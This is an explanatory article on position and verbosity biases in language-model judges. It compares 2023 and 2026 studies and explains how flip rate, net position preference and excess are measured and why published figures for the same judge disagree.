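# Do position and verbosity biases in model judges shrink as the judges grow stronger?

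## What are position bias and verbosity bias, and why might stronger judges have less of them?

A model judge is a language model that compares or scores answers written by models or people. Chat assistants are hard to evaluate because they produce essays, advice and code for which there is no answer key. Paying people to read the answers is slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes an answer good. Researchers therefore use model judges instead. A judge's verdict can depend on things that should not matter, such as which of two answers comes first (position bias) and how long an answer is (verbosity bias). In 2023 the most capable judge showed the least of both biases, which suggested that they might disappear as models improved.

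### How a judge compares two answers

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines model judging as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material under evaluation, C is its context (mostly a prompt template), ⊕ combines the two into one prompt, P is the language model, and E is the resulting score, label or choice. In a pairwise comparison, x consists of one question and two answers, and E names the better answer. Some prompts force the judge to choose even when it finds no difference, some allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. A judge can instead grade one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10, so the order of answers has no effect, although length can still sway the grade.

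*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical prompt for pairwise comparison. The judge has to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and end with A, B or C, where C is a tie. The prompt also includes explicit instructions to disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. The judges therefore showed the biases reported in the paper despite being instructed to avoid them. The instructions also conflict slightly, because "level of detail" is one of the criteria and a longer answer usually looks more detailed.

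Zheng and colleagues compared model judges' verdicts with those of 58 human experts, most of them graduate students, on their benchmark, MT-Bench. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Three years later, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) called model judges the dominant way of evaluating language models.

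The verdicts serve two main purposes, one of which is ranking models. A benchmark such as AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers with a baseline's and reports the win rate, the share of comparisons that the model wins. To compare many models with one another, researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score such that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. A judge that favours long answers will rank wordy models higher, a distortion that *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes for GPT-4.

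The other purpose is preference training, in which developers train a model on judgments of which of two answers is better, either directly or through a reward model. A reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) explain in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. People used to supply most of the judgments for training reward models, but model judges have become integral to that training, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). A judge's bias can therefore pass to the next generation of models, some of which will themselves work as judges. Many recent judges are also reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before giving a verdict and so can check both answers first.

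### The two biases

A judge has position bias when its verdict depends on the order of the answers. Suppose the question is whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, an example Lukassen and colleagues take from an earlier benchmark. One answer is 3.8 and the other is 3.11. A judge biased towards the first answer picks the correct one when it comes first, but the wrong one when the answers are swapped. Position bias can also favour the last answer.

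A judge has verbosity bias when an answer's length affects the verdict beyond what that length adds to the answer's quality. In the same example, the judge might prefer "As we all know, in mathematics, 3.11 is greater than 3.8", which is longer but wrong, to the bare statement that 3.8 is larger. Like position bias, verbosity bias can go in either direction, since a judge may also mark an answer down for length that does no harm.

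Verbosity bias is harder to establish than position bias. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality, so any change in the verdict beyond chance is an error. But longer answers are often more complete, so a judge that prefers them may be right. Researchers therefore test for verbosity bias with padding, text that lengthens an answer without adding information. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a paper on reducing bias, adds a second test in which the judge chooses between a complete answer and a cut-off version of it. A judge that only counts words prefers the longer text in both tests. A judge that responds to quality prefers the complete answer to the cut-off one, but calls the padded answer and the original a tie or leans towards the original.

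### What the 2023 tests found

Zheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for both biases. For position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer the first turn of each MT-Bench question twice, with some randomness, to get pairs of very similar answers. They then gave each judge every pair in both orders. For verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

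| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Preferred the padded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% |

(Unreadable verdicts make up the rest of the order test.)

In one example from the padding test, the padded answer to a question about the central dogma of molecular biology explained transcription and translation twice each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both chose it, citing its greater detail. GPT-4 identified the repetition and chose the shorter answer.

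These results come from models that newer ones have long since overtaken. GPT-4 was the most capable of the three judges and did best on both tests, which made it plausible at the time that more capable judges would be less biased. Later measurements partly support this. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in the spring of 2026 and found almost no correlation between verdicts and length, though a few judges still clearly favoured one position.

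The 2023 evidence was weaker than it looks in the table. The padding test had only 23 items, of which GPT-4 failed two and the other judges 21 each, and a repeated list is about the easiest padding to spot. The order test was deliberately hard, and Zheng and colleagues point out that even people could not always tell the two answers apart. The ranking of the judges also depended on the prompt. When the judges had to score each answer instead of naming the better one, GPT-3.5 reached 55.0% consistency and GPT-4 only 51.2%. When the assistants were renamed, Claude-v1 rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, ahead of GPT-3.5, because much of its apparent preference for the first position had been a preference for the label "Assistant A". For such reasons, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as the combination of model version, prompt format, criteria, decoding settings, software for reading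 the verdict, and serving system, so changing the prompt produces a new judge.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

"Stronger" can mean at least three things: newer, larger, or more accurate at judging. Nobody needed to define the term when comparing three judges from one year, but a comparison of dozens of judges needs a definition.

Newer or larger judges are not always more accurate, as the release dates and accuracies that Norman and colleagues list show. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, agreed with human experts on 78.8% of MT-Bench comparisons, the lowest figure of all 21 judges. Mixtral 8x22B, almost two years older, reached 80.3%. Qwen 3 8B, a far smaller model that came out a year after Mixtral, reached 81.0%. On JudgeBench, a benchmark whose items have objectively correct verdicts, the two were about level at 64.5% and 65.6%. Of release date, size and accuracy, size is the hardest to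 study, because the developers of the leading commercial models seldom disclose it. Most claims about size therefore rest on open models, or on comparisons between a company's cheap and expensive models.

Accuracy is not a single quantity either. After Norman and colleagues corrected for chance agreement, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. MT-Bench records which answers experts preferred, and a judge can match those preferences without being able to find the error in a proof.

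Accuracy is also tied to position bias by definition. If one answer is correct and the judge changes its choice when the answers are swapped, it was wrong in one of the two orders. Large order effects must therefore lower a judge's accuracy, so a correlation between accuracy and low position bias partly follows from how the two are measured. A judge's age and size have no such link to position bias, so they are a fairer test of whether general progress removes it.

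A model can become a better judge without growing at all. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its consistency on the order test rose from 15.0% to 65.0%, exactly GPT-4's figure. Part of the gain was mechanical, since the untrained model often gave verdicts in a form that the software could not read, and the trained version had only to pick one of three labels. But errors of format accounted for 22.5% of the untrained model's results, too few to explain a rise of 50 points. Newness guarantees little by itself. Lukassen and colleagues found that ordinary language models of 2026 hardly change their verdicts after a swap, whereas all eight typed decision models they tested from the same year do. (A typed decision model returns a probability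 for each allowed answer and writes no text.)

### Two explanations

One explanation for why stronger judges might be less biased is that a judge relies on order or length when it cannot tell which answer is better, so the bias shrinks as the judge gets better at detecting differences in quality. A rival explanation is that training rewarded certain presentations, so the judge favors them even when it can tell which answer is better.

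A model by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, puts the difference into symbols. Leaving out a term for answers from the judge's own model family, the probability that a judge picks the answer in first place, A, over the answer in second place, B, is

P(A) = σ( γ(s_A − s_B) + β_pos + β_len·L ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here s_A and s_B are the quality scores of the models that wrote the answers, and L is positive when A is longer. The sensitivity γ measures how strongly the judge responds to differences in quality. The two β terms measure its preference for the first position and for longer answers, and either can be negative. The first explanation involves a small γ, and the second involves a large β.

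A judge with β_pos = 1 that compares two equally good answers of equal length picks the first 73% of the time, whatever its sensitivity γ. If the second answer is better by one unit, a judge with γ = 1 picks each answer half the time, because the pull towards the first position exactly cancels the difference in quality. A judge with γ = 4 picks the worse answer only 5% of the time, so it looks almost unbiased on this pair even though its pull towards the first position is just as strong. Measured bias can therefore fall without the pull weakening, and a test on equally good answers can still detect the pull at full strength.

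If judges show these biases mainly because they can't tell which answer is better, both biases should shrink together on ordinary pairs as judges become more accurate, and the remaining bias should occur mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality. Early evidence fits the second prediction. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a close rival, and on 98.8% when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models comparing text passages by their relevance to a search query. The models reversed their choice after a swap more often when the passages were closer in relevance, and they rarely chose the worse passage in both orders.

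*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern across 15 judges. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper inferred the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted every reversal as a tie, so frequent reversals make the gap look small by construction. A more secure finding is that the most capable judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time when they saw an identical prompt again, so whatever a judge falls back on is stable, not random.

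If learned taste is the main cause, the bias need not shrink as judges become more accurate. It should persist on pairs that the judge can tell apart, differ between model families with different training, and change when developers change the training data. It could reverse, for example if developers began to penalise wordiness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a hint of this in reward models. An older model picked the correct solution to a math problem more often when that solution was the wordy one, while four newer models did so more often when it was the concise one.

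The two biases may have different causes, and taste is the more likely explanation for verbosity bias. A reward model typically scores one answer at a time, so it can reward length but not position. A judge could still learn to favor the first answer from training on comparisons, if the better answer came first more often than not. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from either the training data or the left-to-right architecture of language models, but left the question open. An effect of architecture would not fit either explanation neatly, because it would favor one position consistently, as a taste would, but changing the preference data might not remove it.

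## How are the two biases measured, and why can two studies of the same judge disagree?

To decide between the two explanations, we need figures that are comparable across studies, and published figures often aren't. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 26% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of two answers, while Norman and colleagues reported a position bias of only 4.5 percentage points for the same model. Both figures could be right, because they come from different formulas, different pairs of answers and different rules about ties.

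### Flip rate and net position preference

Suppose a judge sees N pairs of answers, each in both orders, and always has to name a winner. Let v be the answer it prefers in the original order and v′ the answer it prefers after the swap. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the two differ:

F = (number of pairs with v ≠ v′) / N

Here, a verdict is the answer the judge prefers, regardless of its label. A judge that replies "A" both times has flipped its verdict, because the label A belonged to a different answer each time.

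The net position preference counts slots instead. If p₁ is the share of all 2N verdicts that went to the answer shown first, then

net preference = p₁ − 0.5

Suppose Judge X compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks the first-shown answer both times on 30 pairs and sticks to the same answer on the other 70, so its flip rate is 30%. On the 70 stable pairs, the preferred answer is shown first once and second once, which gives 70 verdicts for each position. The 30 unstable pairs add 60 verdicts for the first position. The first-shown answer therefore wins 130 of 200 times, or 65%, which is a net preference of 15 points above an even split.

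Judge Y is also stable on 70 pairs, but it follows the first position on 15 pairs and the second position on 15. Its flip rate is again 30%. It picks the first-shown answer 100 of 200 times, so its net preference is zero.

More generally, if a judge picks whichever answer is shown first on a share F₁ of the pairs and whichever is shown second on a share F₂, its flip rate is F₁ + F₂ and its net preference is (F₁ − F₂)/2. The net preference can therefore never exceed half the flip rate, but it can be zero at any flip rate.

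Which measure matters more depends on how the judge is used. If a benchmark always shows the tested model's answer first, Judge X inflates that model's win rate by 15 points, while Judge Y does not change the average win rate. For preference training, where the model learns from each verdict, Judge Y is as unreliable as Judge X.

Perplexity Decider, one of the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, is a judge like Y. It gave the same verdicts when given the same prompts again, but changed 8% of them after a swap, and the changes in each direction cancelled out almost exactly. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 had nearly equal flip rates, 18.9% and 18.1%, but net preferences of 19.2 and 2.0 points. Qwen's two figures need some caution, because a flip rate of 18.9% allows a net preference of at most 9.5 points when every verdict names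 a winner. The figures come from separate runs, and the judge could also declare a tie in both, so one or both of these facts must explain the gap.

### The CALM benchmark and the excess

Swapping is one case of a more general test, which changes a feature that should not matter and checks whether the verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2024) uses this idea in a benchmark called CALM, which covers 12 biases. Each pairwise test starts from a prompt P = (I, Q, R₁, R₂), which contains an instruction, a question and two answers, of which R₁ is the better. A change g then alters one answer or the instruction and nothing else, for example P̂ = (I, Q, R₁, g(R₂)). For position bias, the change swaps the order of the answers. For verbosity bias, a language model lengthens an answer. Other tests add a fake citation, or a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer one of the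 answers. The change must preserve the answer's correctness and meaning but be large enough for a biased judge to react.

The test compares a judge with itself, so it needs no human verdicts. CALM uses different answer pairs for the two biases. The position test uses 439 questions from preference-training datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The verbosity test uses 500 mathematics and science questions, for which GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers that both reach the correct result, one less clearly than the other. In one example, the better answer works out the price of a pen in plain steps, and the worse one does the same sums in slang.

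The answer pairs in CALM's verbosity test are much easier to tell apart than those in its position test. Lukassen and colleagues report that, on CALM's unaltered prompts, GPT-4o picked the better answer 99% of the time in the mathematics and science set used for verbosity and 65% of the time in the set used for position. A judge can therefore appear to have less verbosity bias than position bias partly because the verbosity pairs were easier.

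Ye and colleagues score a judge with two rates. Let y be its verdict on the original prompt, ŷ its verdict on the altered prompt, and y′ its verdict when it receives the original prompt a second time:

robustness rate RR = share of prompts with ŷ = y

consistency rate CR = share of prompts with y′ = y

In the position test, the robustness rate is simply one minus the flip rate. The consistency rate shows how much of the flipping would have happened anyway. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other to get the excess, the share of verdicts that the change alters minus the share that plain repetition alters:

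E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

A third judge shows why the subtraction is useful. Judge Z has no position bias, but its verdicts on close pairs are unstable, and 30 of 100 verdicts change whenever the same prompts are repeated. Swapping the order also changes about 30, in both directions, so Judge Z can't be distinguished from Judge Y without repeating the prompts.

| Judge | Follows first position | Follows second position | Changes on repetition | Flip rate | Net preference | Excess |
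|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 15 points | 30 points |
| Y | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30% | 0 | 30 points |
| Z | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30% | 0 | 0 |

(The first three columns of numbers count pairs out of 100.)

Subtracting the reversals that repetition alone produces can change how real judges rank. In the position test of Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o had similar robustness rates of 0.818 and 0.776. Their consistency rates were 0.856 and 0.925, so the excess is about 4 points for GPT-4-Turbo and 15 for GPT-4o. Repetition alone could account for most of GPT-4-Turbo's reversals. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar effect with Clef, a typed decision model, and Qwen3.8-27B, the language model it is built on. A swap changed about 14% of Clef's verdicts and 15% of Qwen's, but the excess was 14 points for Clef and only 6 for Qwen, which changes more of its verdicts on repetition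 alone. Across eleven of their tests, the typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model in eight by the robustness rate, but in three by the excess.

The excess has a flaw of its own, which is that it can come out too small. With two possible verdicts, a random change can undo a change caused by the swap. Suppose order alone would reverse 30% of Judge X's verdicts, and chance independently reverses another 10%. A verdict ends up changed if exactly one of the two acts, which happens in 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 34% of cases. Repetition changes 10%, so the excess is 24 points instead of 30. In symbols, if order changes a share q of verdicts and chance a share r,

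E = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r − r = q(1 − 2r)

If chance and order act independently, the excess falls short of the true effect q by a fraction 2r, where r is the share of verdicts that change when a prompt is repeated. For a judge that repeats 91% of its verdicts, the loss is about 18% of the true effect. Dividing the excess by 1 − 2r would correct this, but Lukassen and colleagues decided against it because independence is doubtful and the division magnifies the noise in estimates for the least consistent judges. Chance and order probably act on the same close pairs, in which case more changes cancel and the excess falls further below q. The excess never rises above q, provided that chance changes verdicts on altered prompts as often as on repeated ones.

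A judge with a low excess can therefore still be unreliable. Judge Z has an excess of zero, yet its verdicts on many of the pairs are arbitrary when it is asked only once. Users can estimate how many reversals to expect from the flip rate, but they need the excess to identify the cause.

### Ties and missing verdicts

The judges so far have had to pick a winner. If Judge X may also declare a tie, it might do so in both orders on 20 of the 30 pairs where it used to pick whichever answer came first. Its flip rate would fall from 30% to 10% because it no longer picks a winner on those 20 pairs, but its pull towards the first answer may be as strong as ever.

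Ties also make some verdicts hard to classify, as when a judge prefers one answer in the original order but calls a tie after the swap. Norman and colleagues count any change of verdict as a flip. A stricter rule counts a flip only when the judge switches its preference from one answer to the other, which gives a lower flip rate from the same replies.

Studies also define net preference differently. Norman and colleagues use the absolute value of P(A wins) − 0.5, where A is the first position. *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 paper on reducing bias, uses P(prefers A) − P(prefers B) in its bias scores. For Judge X, which picks the first answer 65% of the time, the first formula gives 0.15 and the second gives 0.30. For a fair judge that calls a tie 20% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the second formula gives zero. The first gives 0.10 if ties stay in the total, because the first answer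 wins only 40% of all comparisons.

Some judges return no usable verdict or score the two answers as exactly tied. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave no verdict on about 2% of the requests from Lukassen and colleagues, mostly because it refused to judge sexual role-play. Typed decision models sometimes gave both answers a probability of exactly one half. Three of these models always returned option A when that happened, so a naive count would have recorded a bias toward the first position. Lukassen and colleagues dropped such cases. That is the safer choice, but it slightly understates the bias of a model that goes from a clear verdict to an even split when the answers are swapped.

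### GPT-4o in four studies

The published figures for GPT-4o now make more sense.

| Study | Pairs | Ties allowed | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 439 preference pairs | No | 22% of verdicts changed; excess 15 points |
| Lukassen and colleagues | The same 439 pairs | No | 26% of verdicts changed; excess 21 points |
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench | Yes | Net preference 4.5 points |
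| *Judging the Judges* | 50 pairs of identical answers | Yes | P(A) − P(B) of at most 0.04 in size |

The top two rows are close, as they should be. Part of the difference may come from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Ye and colleagues set it to 0.7, and GPT-4o repeated 92.5% of its verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues set it to 0, and GPT-4o repeated 95.4%.

Much of the gap to the third row comes from the use of a different formula. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, an answer's share of GPT-4o's verdicts fell by 22 or 23 points when it moved from first to second place. That corresponds to a net preference of about 11 points, which is the figure comparable to 4.5. The tie option and the different pairs could explain the rest of the gap.

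The last row uses a different measure, based on pairs of identical answers. A judge that calls these pairs ties scores zero, however it behaves when the answers differ. *Judging the Judges* also ran GPT-4o on 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, where it called a tie 4% of the time. When the judge saw each pair in both orders, and any disagreement counted as a tie, the share rose to 21%. So order, with perhaps a little randomness, changed the verdict on roughly one pair in six. The paper therefore describes GPT-4o's position bias as negligible, but not its "position sensitivity". Citing only the first finding would wrongly suggest that order didn't affect GPT-4o's verdicts.

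Two studies that measure the same excess can still disagree on whether it is a bias. Lukassen and colleagues call an excess a bias only when its whole 95% interval lies above 5 points. Qwen3.8-27B does not meet this rule, because its excess of 6 points has an interval from 2 to 10. Of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, 81 showed a statistically significant excess, but only 43 passed this stricter rule.

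### Which answer carries the padding

CALM tests for verbosity bias by padding the worse answer. This makes sense if judges favor length, since a judge that rewards padding will switch to the worse answer. But a judge that penalizes padding also passes the test, because it already preferred the better answer and the padding only strengthens that preference.

Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 97 of 100 pairs and marks down any padded answer. Padding the worse answers can change at most three verdicts, all from wrong to right, so the measured robustness rate would be at least 0.97 even if the judge reacts strongly to length. Padding the better answers could change the other 97 verdicts.

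Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded each answer in turn. When the worse answer was padded, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 3 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, and its accuracy rose from 94% to 98%. When the better answer was padded, it changed 19, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 75%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favors padded answers, showed the reverse. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% with padding on the worse answer and rose from 86% to 95% with padding on the better one. Neither rise reflects better judgment, because both resulted from the judge's bias for or against padding.

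A robustness rate also doesn't show the direction of a bias. Ye and colleagues observed that some judges avoided very long answers while others favored them, and both reactions lower the rate. Reporting the change in the padded answer's share of verdicts shows the direction. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that share rose 13 points when the worse answer was padded and 9 points when the better answer was padded. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it fell 4 and 19 points, respectively.

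The placement of the better answer can also hide position bias. CALM's released data always show the better answer first, so a judge that favours the first position looks accurate on the original prompts. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order to prevent this.

When a judge switches away from a padded answer, it has less clearly made a mistake than when it switches because the answers' order was swapped. The two answers in these pairs differ mainly in clarity, which padding reduces. If padding removes the better answer's advantage, a careful human reader might switch too. Lukassen and colleagues raise this objection to their own test of emotional tone, and it applies about as strongly to padding.

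### Simple measures of length

A signed score on padded pairs is the most direct measure of verbosity bias:

S = (verdicts for the longer answer − verdicts for the shorter answer) / all verdicts

S runs from −1, for a judge that always takes the shorter answer, to +1, for one that always takes the longer. A tie counts as zero. Like the net position preference, S can be zero for a judge that favors longer answers on some pairs and shorter ones on others, or for one that calls every pair a tie.

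The score requires checking which answer is actually longer. *Judging the Judges* had a model expand 50 answers, but in 16 pairs the intended expansion came out shorter than the original. The paper's first version treated the intended expansion as the longer answer anyway, and reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers. The revision used actual length, and the scores of three of the five judges changed sign, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's going from −0.24 to +0.40.

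Even the corrected score combines 34 properly expanded pairs with 16 misfiled pairs, in which the expansion came out shorter than its source. Over all 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's original score of −0.24 and corrected score of +0.40 are totals of −12 and +20. If both versions scored the same verdicts, the correction changed only the sign of the misfiled pairs, so these must have contributed +16 to the new total and the other 34 only +4. Gemini would then have chosen the longer text in all 16 misfiled pairs and been nearly neutral (+0.12) on the rest. The same arithmetic changes Claude Sonnet 4's corrected score from −0.12 to −0.65 on the properly expanded pairs. An expansion shorter than its source may have left something out, in which case choosing the longer text was sensible.

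The other simple measure needs no padding. It is the correlation, over ordinary pairs, between the difference in length and the verdict:

r = corr( length of A − length of B, verdict ), with the verdict coded +1 for A and −1 for B

The correlation between an answer's length and a judge's preference for it is easy to compute on any benchmark, but longer answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge can show a positive correlation. Some researchers therefore use a regression to hold length constant, or compare a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

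The correlation is also invalid if "A" means a slot in one column of the data and a particular answer in the other. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer might see two pairs in both orders, each with a 300-word answer and a 100-word answer. In the table's "by answer" columns, A and B still refer to the same texts after the swap.

| Pair and order | Length difference by slot | Length difference by answer | Verdict by slot | Verdict by answer |
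|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, original (300, 100) | +200 | +200 | +1 | +1 |
| Pair 1, swapped (100, 300) | −200 | +200 | −1 | +1 |
| Pair 2, original (100, 300) | −200 | −200 | −1 | −1 |
| Pair 2, swapped (300, 100) | +200 | −200 | +1 | −1 |

If both columns are by slot, or both are by answer, every positive difference goes with a positive verdict and the correlation is 1. If lengths are by slot and verdicts by answer, the four products are +200, −200, +200 and −200, which sum to zero, so the correlation is zero. The correlation is also zero if lengths are by answer and verdicts by slot, so either mismatch makes a judge that decides on length alone appear to ignore length.

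This possibility affects how to interpret the finding by Norman and colleagues that verdicts hardly correlate with length. They computed the correlation over pairs shown in both orders, and their formula, len(A) − len(B), fits either reading of A. All 21 correlations are below 0.011, whereas a judge that tossed a coin on all 2,391 MT-Bench pairs in both orders would typically get a correlation about 0.014 away from zero. Cancellation would produce values this small. Other explanations are possible, since the judges saw the same pairs and their results are not independent, but the near-zero correlations are weak evidence that verbosity bias has gone.

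## How far have order effects fallen since 2023?

Order effects have fallen a long way, at least for judges that explain their verdicts. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues gave seven judges the same pairs and prompt. The excess was 37 and 21 points for the two older judges and at most 6 for the five newer ones. In a larger study from June 2026, by Norman and colleagues, the newest judges had smaller order effects overall, but two recent frontier models did worse than GPT-4o. In a third study, a small model from late 2025 chose the second answer in both orders on most pairs.

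### The same pairs for old and new judges

Lukassen and colleagues tested seven judges on the 439 preference pairs from CALM's position test, whose questions range from code to role play. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are the only judges from the 2024 study by Ye and colleagues that are still available, and the other five came out in 2026. Each judge received every pair twice in one order and once with the answers swapped. It wrote a short explanation and then had to name a winner. The prompt told it to avoid position bias.

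| Judge | Agreed with the dataset's label | Changed by swap | Changed by repetition | Excess, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 41% | 4% | 37 (32 to 42) |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 26% | 5% | 21 (17 to 25) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76% | 5% | 2% | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 7% | 4% | 3 (1 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 4% | 3% | 1 (−1 to 3) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 10) |
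| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72% | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 9) |

The older judges' reversals nearly all favored the first answer. The flip rates and the change in an answer's share of verdicts when it moves to second place imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo chose whichever answer came first on about 40% of pairs and whichever came second on about 1%. For GPT-4o, the figures are about 24% and 2%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, they are about 8% and 7%, so its net preference is close to zero.

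Lukassen and colleagues conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges. This conclusion fits GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash better than Qwen and Haiku, whose intervals reach 10 and 9 points. Only Gemini's excess is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The older judges favored the first answer despite the instruction to ignore the order. The instruction may have helped the newer judges, which could be better at following instructions. Every prompt in the test included it, so the results cannot distinguish a weaker bias towards the first answer from better instruction-following.

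The newer judges also agreed more often with the datasets' labels, and steadier verdicts explain only part of that gain. On pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, GPT-4o agreed with the label about 70% of the time, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash about 81%.

Memorization could explain some of the fall in order effects. The pairs come from public preference-training datasets, and Lukassen and colleagues warn that the models may have seen some of them. A model that has learned which answer the dataset prefers would choose it in either order. If that happened, the fall would be smaller on pairs the models had not seen.

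### The exceptions among 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature 0. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 pairs), JudgeBench (350 items) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer). The study reports the net position preference of all 21 judges on MT-Bench and the flip rates of 17 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, but no order results for RewardBench.

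| Judge | Released | Net preference, in points (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | Apr 2024 | 5.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 4.7 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 5.7 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 0.2 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 5.3 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Apr 2025 | 5.0 | – | – |
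| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Apr 2025 | 12.5 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Apr 2025 | 19.2 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.8 | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B | Aug 2025 | 3.7 | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 4.1 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 9.4 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 0.4 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0.4 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
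| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 5.2 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 1.5 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 3.8 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 8.3 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 1.3 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Mar 2026 | 2.0 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

The median net preference is 5.2 points for the four judges from 2024, 5.0 for the nine from 2025 and 1.8 for the eight from 2026. The spread among judges within 2025 and within 2026 is wider than the difference between those two years' medians. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest figure of all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came out a month later, has the second highest.

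GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 are the most surprising exceptions. Both are reasoning models well over a year newer than GPT-4o, yet their net preferences are about twice as large as GPT-4o's. Norman and colleagues had predicted that these two and Gemini 3.1 Pro would stay below 5 points, but only Gemini did.

This was a poor test of reasoning, however, because the study turned off built-in reasoning wherever it could, to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran without any, while the two Gemini Pro models kept a budget of 128 tokens, enough for a few sentences. This difference may explain part of the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

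The high figures for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek may also exaggerate their preference for one position. Like Qwen 3 8B's, they exceed half the flip rate, which is the most that order alone should produce. DeepSeek's flip rate of 8.8% can account for at most 4.4 of its 9.4 points, and GPT-5.4's can account for at most 5.7 of its 8.3. Nine of the 17 judges with flip rates exceed this limit, probably because of ties. If the total includes ties, a judge with no preference for either position would reach about DeepSeek's figure by calling 19% of comparisons ties. GPT-4o's 4.5 points may include ties too, so the newer models may not be more biased than GPT-4o.

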